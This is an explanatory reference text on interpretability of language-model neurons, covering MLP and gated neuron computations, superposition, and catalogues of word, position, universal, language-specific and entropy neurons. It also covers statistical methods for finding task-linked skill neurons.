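# Finding the building blocks that language models learn by reading their neurons

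## What a neuron is, and what would make it a building block

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Engineers design the network and its training procedure, but they do not write the rules it uses to make predictions. Those rules are contained in billions of numbers learned during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the rules from the network's internal computations. Among the first parts they studied were neurons, small units that each take in many numbers and produce one.

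*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 examined individual neurons in recurrent networks, an earlier design of language model. They found some that tracked quotation marks, line length, brackets and negation, although nobody had labelled any of these in the training text. Finding such a neuron is much easier than determining whether it helps the network solve its task or its activity merely correlates with certain words.

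### Learning from unlabelled text

Language models learn mostly by self-supervised training, which uses raw text and no human labels. In next-token prediction the model sees the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and must estimate

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example "The Earth revolves around the ...", where a good model puts a high probability on "sun". The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. If that token is "sun", the loss is about 0.11 when the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gave it 0.1. Masked prediction instead hides a token inside the text, as in "The Earth ... around the sun", so the model can use the words on both sides.

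Training should favour reusable units, because a network has a limited number of neurons and the number of possible sentences is endless. Storing every continuation separately would not help the network predict new sentences, whereas a unit that marks a plural subject lowers the loss wherever a verb has to agree. But word statistics lower the loss too. "Revolves around the" precedes "sun" in so much text that a count of neighbouring words would get the example right without representing an orbit.

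Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained masked models on sentences whose words they had shuffled. After further training on particular tasks, the models still reached high accuracy on many of them, including some that other researchers had designed so that a model that ignores word order would fail. The further training may have taught the models part of what the shuffled text lacked. Still, passing a test that such a model can pass is poor evidence that a model has learned grammar. Models can also predict accurately while representing their subject incompletely. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes models that predicted the next step of a route almost perfectly, yet often had no coherent internal map of the streets and produced invalid routes.

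There is evidence on the other side. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) examines how a token for a thing in the surroundings comes to help a model predict the spoken word for it. At successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the study compared this improvement in prediction with how often the two tokens occurred within the same 512-token stretch. Co-occurrence mattered early in training, but later gains diverged from it. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) cites earlier work on a model that learned only from sequences of moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. Researchers could change the model's output by altering that representation.

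*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives less direct support for the same conclusion. It proves that optimising next-token prediction in a recurrent network can yield text whose next $k$ tokens no algorithm of bounded description length can distinguish from real ones. The theorem covers only the network's output, so we have to look inside the network to learn what it contains.

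### One MLP layer, step by step

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, treats a text as a row of positions, one for each token. At each position it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds. A layer has two parts: attention, which carries information from one position to another, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer $i$ as

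$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of attention and $m^{(i)}$ that of the MLP.

The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP. Call the stream that enters it, after a rescaling step, $x$. A plain neuron has a list of input weights $w_{\text{in}}$, a constant $b$ and a list of output weights $w_{\text{out}}$. Its activation is

$$h = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b).$$

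The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then adds the vector $h\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. The layer's output is the sum of these vectors over all its neurons, plus a constant in some models. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) write in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries.

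For example, let the stream be three numbers, $x = (2, 1, 0)$, with $w_{\text{in}} = (1, 1, 0)$, $b = -1$, $w_{\text{out}} = (0, 0, 1)$ and no rescaling. The neuron computes $2 + 1 - 1 = 2$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the stream becomes $(2, 1, 2)$. If the middle entry of $x$ had been $-1$, the sum would have been 0 and the neuron would have added nothing.

Many newer models use a gated neuron instead. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with the variant called SwiGLU. A SwiGLU neuron compares the stream with two lists of weights and multiplies the results:

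$$h = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the stream is still $(2, 1, 0)$ and the output weights are the same, with $w_{\text{gate}} = (1, 0, 0)$ and $w_{\text{in}} = (0, 1, 0)$. The gate gives $\text{Swish}(2) \approx 1.76$ and the other product is 1, so the neuron adds about 1.76 to the third entry. If the middle entry is $-1$ instead, the activation is about $-1.76$, and the neuron subtracts that amount from the third entry. If the first entry is $-2$ and the middle entry is 1, the gate gives only about $-0.24$ and is nearly shut.

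So a gated neuron can act strongly in two opposite ways. Feldhus and Kopf say that a neuron has fired when its activation is positive, which suits ReLU but ignores the negative activations of a SwiGLU neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in the openly released model OLMo-7B that promotes the word "when" through its negative activations. They also point out that reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's effect on the stream unchanged, so the sign of an activation can only be interpreted together with the output weights.

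### Why single neurons are natural units, and why many are hard to read

The stream is also a list of numbers, but its individual entries have no special standing that would justify reading them one by one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment. If we apply an invertible linear transformation to a representation such as a word embedding, and undo it in the weights that come next, the model behaves exactly as before, but every entry now means something else.

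The trick fails at the hidden layer of an MLP, because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately. ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees, it becomes $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. So the computation depends on the neurons' axes. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, and say that it encourages concepts to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it. To account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with subjects, Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred times fewer units when the units were neurons than when they were entries of the MLP's output. They suggest the privileged basis as the likely reason.

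Neurons often do not correspond to single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and no short description of it will be both true and complete.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number it can hold grows exponentially with $n$ if the angles may differ slightly from 90 degrees. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most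 important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength also registers as its neighbour at a strength of about 0.31. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together.

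*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports what appears to be the same thing in real language models. Many neurons respond to the phrase "social security", and each also responds to a different set of other things. The sum of their responses marks the phrase clearly, though no single neuron's response does.

Superposition need not be the whole explanation, and Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Bricken and colleagues give a calculation in which a mixed neuron improves prediction without superposition. Suppose four kinds of input, A to D, are equally common, each has its own correct next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron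 is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The mixed neuron gives better predictions, so there is no reason to expect that training for prediction will always produce neurons that people find easy to interpret.

### Tools for reading and for changing

Researchers have two ways to study more than one neuron at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a much larger set. Each feature is a direction in activation space. In the run they studied most closely, Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Researchers still disagree about whether such features are better units than neurons. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a subject is plural, from a model's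 activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

To find out whether a model uses a unit, researchers have to change the unit's activation and compare the output with the original. In ablation, they replace the activation with zero, its average or its value on another input, though each choice has drawbacks. In steering, they multiply the activation or set it to a chosen value, and check whether the output changes as predicted. Arora and colleagues, for instance, found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state. By steering these neurons, they changed which state capital the model named.

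### Four requirements for a building block

With these tools one can say what a neuron, or a small set of neurons, would have to do to count as a building block:

1. It responds to a concept, beyond the word that usually carries the concept.
2. The model uses it, so that changing its activation changes the output in the way its description predicts.
3. It serves on new content, outside the examples that led researchers to it.
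4. It combines with other parts of the model to give the answer.

The list is this reference's synthesis, though most of its requirements have precedents. Bricken and colleagues want a feature to be active under conditions that make sense across diverse data, and to have downstream effects that fit those conditions. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge". Their example of a readable neuron is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when researchers manipulate it. The first requirement on the list is stricter, since a neuron tied only to the word "blue" might fit their example.

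An invented case shows how the requirements come apart. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that fires at the word "not" in "The lamp is not on, so the room is", where the model goes on to predict "dark". The neuron may detect only the word. It may detect negation but have no effect on this answer. Or it may help to reverse the answer from "bright" to "dark". The three readings predict different results:

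| Test | Word only | Negation, unused here | Part of the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read "whether or not the lamp is on" | fires | silent | silent |
| Read "The lamp is never on" | silent | fires | fires |
| Ablate it in "The lamp is not on, so the room is" | answer stays "dark" | answer stays "dark" | answer moves towards "bright" |
| Ablate it in "The lamp is not off, so the room is" | answer stays "bright" | answer stays "bright" | answer moves towards "dark" |

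The top two rows test the first requirement. "Not only" would be an unfair test phrase, because a next-token model that has reached "not" hasn't seen "only" yet. The ablations test the second requirement, but only for this particular answer. The model might still use a word detector elsewhere, for example to make "yet" more likely right after "not", but it wouldn't be using it as negation. To test the third requirement, the researcher would repeat everything with locked doors, silent alarms and made-up nouns. If the effect appeared only with lamps and rooms, a stock phrase would explain it better than negation would.

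The fourth requirement is the reason for testing both "on" and "off". A neuron that pushed towards "dark" at every negation would pass the first ablation and fail the second. To reverse an answer, the model has to combine the negation with the state of the lamp, and it cannot do this at "not" because "on" or "off" comes later. But attention can carry both facts to the last word of the prompt, where a gated neuron like the one in the toy calculation could combine them. Let the first entry of the stream stand for negation, the second for "on" (positive) or "off" (negative), and the third for "dark" (positive) or "bright" (negative). The gated neuron adds 1.76 towards "dark" when the stream is $(2, 1, 0)$, and the same amount towards "bright" when it is $(2, -1, 0)$. If the "not" neuron is the only source of the first entry, ablating it to zero makes that entry 0. Since $\text{Swish}(0) = 0$,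 the gated neuron then adds nothing, and the answer depends on the usual link between a lamp that is on and a bright room.

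## Kinds of neurons found in language models

Most neurons that researchers can describe are simpler than a negation detector. Many fire on one word, and others fire at certain positions in a text, regardless of the words there. Fewer respond to a grammatical role, a topic or a language. Some make the model's prediction more or less confident without representing any content. Researchers compiled most of the catalogues between 2020 and 2024, using GPT-2, OPT, LLaMA-2 and other openly released models that are now old. They have found several of these kinds in more than one family of models, but the number of neurons of each kind varies a good deal.

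### Single words and positions

The simplest thing to record about a neuron is whether it fires. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded this for OPT, a family of Meta models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so every activation is either zero or positive, and there is no need to choose a threshold for firing. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired across over 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics and other text. The researchers call these neurons dead, but acknowledge that some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

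The dead neurons lie in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal with words and short phrases, which are few enough that many can have their own neuron, while later layers have far more concepts to represent than neurons. The number of dead neurons also depends on details of the model's design. The OPT model with 350 million parameters had none, and it normalises the residual stream after each block, while the other OPT models do so before. SwiGLU neurons are almost never exactly zero, so dead neurons can't be counted in the same way in models like Llama 3.

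The study counted a neuron as a single-word detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firings and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens was the current one. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons. One of them, in layer 5, fires on "weather", with or without a capital letter or a space before it.

One can estimate how this neuron affects the prediction by multiplying its output weights by the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final stream into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The "weather" neuron raises the logits of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow the word, and lowers the logit of "weather" itself. Over 80% of the token detectors likewise lower the logit of their own word. This makes some sense, since the stream starts out representing the current token and has to end up representing the next one.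 However, Voita and colleagues inferred these effects from the weights alone and did not test them by changing activations. A neuron that fires on "weather" regardless of context also fails the first requirement by definition.

Position neurons do better on that requirement, because they ignore the words. Let $f_p$ be the share of texts in which a neuron fires at position $p$, and $f$ its firing rate over all $T$ positions. The study measured how much the position reveals about the firing:

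$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \ln\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\ln\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

The score is 0 for a neuron that fires equally often at every position, and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for one that fires at every position in the first half of the text and at none in the second. Voita and colleagues kept neurons that scored above 0.05 and found the same patterns in encyclopedia text, mathematics and code. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on and off over regular ranges of positions, each shifted slightly from the next, so that together they cover the whole text and none is redundant. Such neurons were common in the models below 6.7 billion parameters and absent from the larger ones, which had only coarser position neurons.

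### Patterns and topics

To interpret neurons that respond to more than the current token, researchers often start by treating an MLP layer (also called a feed-forward layer) as a memory. In this view, a neuron's input weights are a key, and its output weights are the value retrieved when the input matches that key. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each key matches a pattern in the preceding text, and that its value favours the tokens likely to come next.

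They tested this on 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, choosing ten at random from each layer. For each neuron, they computed the activation on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes that activated it most. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, described each one, and marked it as shallow (such as a repeated word or phrase) or semantic (a repeated topic).

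The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. One neuron in the first layer, for instance, responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns became more common in layers 10 to 16, and one neuron in the last layer responded to text about television shows. Geva and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on human judgement. They deleted the last token from the prefixes that most activated each of 1,600 neurons. This changed the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, as one would expect if upper-layer neurons depended less on the final word.

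The annotations are weaker evidence than they may seem, because only one person judged each neuron, a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 prefixes, and the strongest activations do not show what a neuron does the rest of the time. An average of 3.6 patterns per neuron is also what one would expect if many of the neurons were polysemantic. A neuron labeled "semantic" may still be responding to particular words. Of the three published examples for the television neuron, two contain "episode" and the third contains "NBC".

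The claim about values is only partly true. Geva and colleagues checked whether the token that a neuron's value promotes most was the actual next token in the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and the rate rose to 3.5% in higher layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but for most neurons the tokens still differed. In at least 68% of cases, the whole layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it, so the prediction came from a sum of many contributions. Voita and colleagues add that position neurons don't fit the scheme, since they match no pattern in the text.

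Researchers still use the key-value interpretation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a claim in its title that is relevant to choosing between neurons and SAE features.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

A network starts from random weights, so a neuron's role might be an accident of one training run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that come back when training starts again from different random weights. They compared five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in this way, and ran them all on the same 100 million tokens. For each neuron $i$ in the first copy they computed the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between its activations and those of every neuron $j$ in another copy $m$, and kept the best match. Because a best match among thousands will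 be fairly high by luck, they subtracted the best match $\bar\rho_{ij}$ obtained after replacing the neurons of copy $m$ by random mixtures of them. The average over the other four copies is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}\right).$$

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ exceeds 0.5, a cut-off they acknowledge is arbitrary. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. These shares are low given that the copies of each model had the same design and training text. The remaining neurons may still be useful, since different copies may spread the same concept over different sets of neurons.

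To sort the universal neurons, the study wrote several hundred automatic labels for tokens, such as "contains a digit" or "is a plural noun", and measured what share of the variation in a neuron's activation each label explained. The largest family consists of neurons for a single word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers. Eighteen letters of the alphabet have neurons that fire most on the letter itself and less on tokens that begin with it. Around layers 4 to 6 there are neurons that depend on the previous token, including one that fires almost exactly when that token contains a comma. Neurons for negation, plurals and verb forms occur at all depths. Among the neurons for topics, one fires most on places in Canada and another on places in Japan. (Other studies have reported neurons for compound phrases, stored facts and arithmetic.)

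Grammatical neurons are the closest to the building blocks we're interested in, but we can't tell from such labels whether a neuron is a negation neuron or only detects words like "not".

Gurnee and colleagues also sorted neurons by their output weights. Some neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and others lower them. Neurons that raise logits become more common from the middle of the network onwards, but near the very end neurons that lower logits are more common. The same pattern appeared in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Oddly, neurons that lower the logits of years fire more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that combining many neurons with partly independent errors gives a better estimate.

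A follow-up paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons appear early and that over 80% of them are still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating these neurons significantly raised the loss, so the models do use them, but this does not show whether a "plural" neuron is used for plurals.

### Neurons tied to one language

A language is more abstract than a word, and it is easy to collect labelled text for it. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron fires on text in each of several languages. They divided these rates by their sum to get shares $p_1, \dots, p_l$, and computed the entropy of the shares:

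$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{l} p_k \ln p_k.$$

Entropy is low when one share is much larger than the rest. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of French tokens and on 1% of the tokens in each of six other languages. Its French share is about 0.91 and its score is about 0.47. A neuron that fired equally often in all seven languages would score $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, provided they fired often in at least one language. In LLaMA-2 70B, this selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons, with 5,153 for Chinese but only 836 for English, the main language of the training text.

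They then set the neurons for one language to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the rating of the Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The damage was less specific between related languages. Zeroing the French neurons lowered the rating of the Spanish answers from 3.51 to 2.29, almost as much as zeroing the Spanish neurons, which lowered it to 2.01.

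It is less clear whether these neurons represent a language or just its words and characters. Most of them are near the model's input and output, with about 7,000 in the second layer and over 1,000 in each of the last four, but only about 100 in each layer from 5 to 47. About a quarter of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese are the same, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters the two languages share. In one of their examples, a model without its Simplified Chinese neurons was asked a question in Simplified Chinese. It still answered in Chinese, but in Traditional characters mixed with English. This looks more like losing a script than losing a language, though it is a single example.

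Later studies have been more sceptical. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) reports that Chinese Llama, which reasons mainly in Chinese whatever the input language, lacks language-specific neurons. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether using such neurons could improve a model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on tasks in English, then tested them in other languages with the neurons for the test language set to typical or high values. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, no setting raised accuracy by a full percentage point. Training only the language neurons worked no better than training randomly chosen ones.

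Mondal and colleagues also argue that setting a neuron to zero does not switch it off, because negative activations can carry information. They compared the neurons chosen by LAPE with neurons chosen by how often they exceed a high percentile of their own activations, and the two sets hardly overlapped. Zeroing the second set left Mistral Nemo's score on Vietnamese questions at 39% exact answers, while setting the same neurons to a low value (their 10th percentile) reduced it to 0%. But zeroing the LAPE set reduced the score from 39% to 13%. The general claim that zeroing does little harm is therefore true of only one of the two sets, and Tang and colleagues' finding that LAPE picks out neurons the model needs still holds. However, the study undermines the idea that a model has one definite set of French or Hindi neurons that one can turn up at will.

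### Neurons that adjust the computation

Some neurons make more sense as controls than as detectors. Gurnee and colleagues describe one, neuron 3594 in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium, that acts on an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) in the next layer. Heads often direct most of their attention to the first token of the text, which effectively switches them off because that token contributes very little. When they removed the neuron's contribution to this head, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

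Entropy neurons control the confidence of the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues noticed one in the last layer of GPT-2 medium because it had large weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Training penalised large weights, so these should have shrunk if they did nothing. The neuron acts through LayerNorm, a step between the last layer and the unembedding that centres the stream and divides it by the standard deviation of its entries. A neuron can write a large number in a direction that the unembedding maps to almost nothing. This increases the divisor, so everything else in the stream shrinks. The logits then move closer together, and the probabilities become more even.

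Suppose the stream has three entries, and the unembedding uses the first two as the logits of two tokens and ignores the third. For simplicity, let the normalisation only divide by the root mean square, as LLaMA does. It turns the stream $(3, 0, 0)$ into about $(1.73, 0, 0)$, which gives the first token a probability of $e^{1.73}/(e^{1.73}+1) \approx 0.85$. If a neuron adds 4 to the third entry, the stream is $(3, 0, 4)$ before normalisation and about $(1.04, 0, 1.39)$ after it, and the first token's probability falls to about 0.74.

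In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on GPT-2 small. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the loss, once letting the divisor change and once holding it fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it made the effect of six entropy neurons much smaller, so most of their effect must pass through the normalisation. They also found that about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions have almost no effect on the unembedding's output, and that the entropy neurons write almost only to those directions.

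The strongest of the six, neuron 2378 in layer 11, lowers the model's confidence when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 tokens of web text and repeated them, which makes the model very confident during the second copy. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, meaning the model became even more confident. Results on repeated phrases in natural text were consistent with this. The neuron's activation also dropped when they disabled induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and greatly reduces it when a confident prediction is wrong.

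Entropy neurons also occur in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2 7B. Normalisation accounts for around 80% of their effect in GPT-2, Phi-2 and LLaMA-2, but only around 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

### Names for the neurons of GPT-2's last layer

The preprint *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) goes further than earlier catalogues in giving neurons linguistic names. It examines the 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and names 27 of them. It assigns each of seven "consensus" neurons a role in grammar or discourse, such as clause continuation (N2), discourse coherence (N1831), and concrete reference, including dates, names and sums of money (N2600). The other twenty make up what Balogh calls an exception handler, which is active mainly when few of the seven fire. One of the twenty, N737, marks paragraph boundaries.

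In the best-supported result, the layer raises the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 on average when none of the seven neurons fires, and lowers it by 0.020 when all seven fire. The effect changes from positive to negative between four and five firing neurons, and the confidence intervals exclude zero for every number of firing neurons.

There is much less evidence for the names. The consensus neurons fire on 79% to 91% of all tokens, so Balogh derives their roles from the words on which they fire unusually often or rarely. The evidence for N2's role is that it fires on "and", "but" and "also" in the middle of a clause and is silent at clause boundaries. Balogh reports no test with other connecting words, or with the same words in another role. Ablation also gives little support, and Balogh accepts that the scheme is "diagnostic, not causal". Zeroing all twenty neurons of the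 exception handler raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.1%, and zeroing the group that contains N737 slightly lowered it.

Some of the names also conflict with earlier work. Stolfo and colleagues had already analysed N2123, N2910, N584 and N2378 as entropy neurons, in a study that Balogh doesn't cite. Balogh places the first two in a "core" that resets the prediction towards words like "the" and "in", and describes the last two as a pair that suppresses wrong candidates. But if these neurons write almost entirely in directions that have little effect on the unembedding's output, the tokens they seem to promote or suppress are weak evidence of what they do. This would also help to explain why zeroing the five core neurons changes perplexity by only 0.2%, even though they supply 54% of the exception handler's output by size.

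Balogh also claims that no other layer has such a readable structure. The evidence is an automatic search for pairs of neurons that fire together, scored by the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which either fires. The highest score in the other eleven layers was 0.384, compared with 0.998 for the core neurons in the last layer. But the same search found nothing above 0.123 in the last layer. It missed the structure already known to be there, so it cannot show that other layers lack one. For now, the 27 names are best treated as hypotheses, drawn from one small model and one kind of text.

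The table compares an example of each main kind of neuron with the four requirements for a building block. "Not shown" means the study in that row offers no direct evidence.

| Example | Concept beyond the word | Used as described | New content | Combines with other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Weather" neuron, OPT-66B (Voita and colleagues) | no | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| Position neuron, OPT-125M (Voita and colleagues) | yes, a range of positions | not shown | yes, three kinds of text | suggested by the shared coverage |
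| Television neuron, 16-layer model (Geva and colleagues) | unclear | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| Canada neuron, GPT-2 medium (Gurnee and colleagues) | unclear | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| Chinese neurons as a set, LLaMA-2 70B (Tang and colleagues) | unclear, may follow characters | partly, other languages suffer too | yes, new questions | not shown |
| Entropy neuron 11.2378, GPT-2 small (Stolfo and colleagues) | yes, though it concerns confidence | yes | yes, natural repeats | yes, with induction heads |
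| Clause neuron N2, GPT-2 small (Balogh) | unclear | not shown | not shown | only as one of seven |

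## Searching for neurons linked to a task

Researchers built most of the catalogues above by starting with a neuron and looking for whatever made it fire. To find task neurons, they start instead with a labelled property or task, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They score every neuron for its link to the labels and keep the neurons with the highest scores. If the scores come from activations, a high score shows that the neuron carries information about the labels. Scores from gradients instead estimate how much each neuron affects the output.

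### Scoring one neuron, then 100,000

Suppose a researcher tests a neuron on 100 reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative. The neuron's average activation on a separate set of training reviews is 0.4, so the researcher guesses "positive" whenever its activation is above 0.4. If that happens for 41 of the positive reviews and 9 of the negative ones, the guess is right for 41 positive and 41 negative reviews, so the accuracy is 82%. A neuron with the opposite pattern would have an accuracy of 18% but be just as informative, because reversing the rule gives 82%. A neuron's score should therefore be the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy.

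If a neuron has nothing to do with sentiment, each of its guesses has a 50% chance of being right. The chance that it scores 65% or more on 100 reviews is about 0.0035, but among 100,000 such neurons, about 350 would score that high, and the best would probably reach about 72%. With 1,000 reviews, the best would reach only about 57%.

Testing on held-out data removes most of these lucky neurons. If the researcher tests the 350 on another 100 reviews, without reversing any rule again, each has about a 0.0018 chance of reaching 65%, so on average fewer than one will pass. The second score is also the one to report, because the search picked the neurons for their high first scores.

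This test misses some errors. If 90% of the reviews are positive, a neuron that is nearly always above its threshold will score about 90% on both sets. To catch this, the researcher can shuffle the labels among the reviews and repeat the whole search. Shuffling breaks any link between activations and labels but keeps the share of positive labels, so the shuffled search will also find neurons that score 90%. It also repeats any extra selection in the method, such as taking each neuron's best score over 20 positions in the text. That gives each neuron up to 20 chances to reach 65% by luck, so the number that do could rise from 350 to about 6,800. Neither control will detect a neuron that merely fires on "great", because that word predicts the label in new reviews too.

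### Skill neurons

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, applied the threshold rule to RoBERTa-base, a masked model with 12 layers. A review has many tokens, so they first had to decide where to read the neurons. Their solution was a soft prompt, a few artificial tokens at the start of the input whose vectors are trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. The search has four steps:

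1. Train the soft prompt until the model fills in the right label word for the task.
2. For each neuron $N$ and prompt token $p$, take the average activation over the training set as the threshold.
3. On the development set, measure the accuracy $\text{Acc}(N,p)$ of guessing the label from the threshold.
4. Keep the neuron's best prompt token, repeat with five separately trained prompts $P_1, \dots, P_5$, and average:

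$$\text{Pred}(N) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\max_{p \in P_i}\max\big(\text{Acc}(N,p),\,1-\text{Acc}(N,p)\big).$$

They split tasks with three labels into two-way decisions and trained a small classifier on the best neuron for each. The table gives accuracies in percent. The last two columns show results from the same search with random, untrained prompts and on a network with random weights.

| Task | Whole model | Best neurons | Random prompt | Random weights | Guessing |
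|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 52.8 | 50.0 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 58.0 | 50.0 |
| Tweet (sentiment) | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 33.3 |
| MNLI (inference) | 76.8 | 74.7 | 39.8 | 32.2 | 33.3 |
| QNLI (inference) | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 54.3 | 50.0 |
| AG News (topic) | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 62.7 | 50.0 |
| DBpedia (topic) | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 60.9 | 50.0 |

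On the film reviews of SST-2, one neuron is nearly as accurate as the whole model. This is less surprising than it sounds, because training the prompt teaches the model to produce the label, and a neuron that encodes the final answer will score as well as one that helps compute it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the neurons already had their roles before the prompt was trained, and the results with random prompts are better evidence for this. That evidence is strong for topics and fairly strong for sentiment, but on MNLI the best neurons were only a few points better than guessing.

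The Tweet row shows why the choice of baseline matters. The best neurons of a random network reached 48.3%, with almost no variation between trials. A classifier that always chose the most common label would produce the same pattern. If that is what happened, the right baseline was about 48%, which the random prompts did not beat. Shuffling the labels would then have revealed this baseline.

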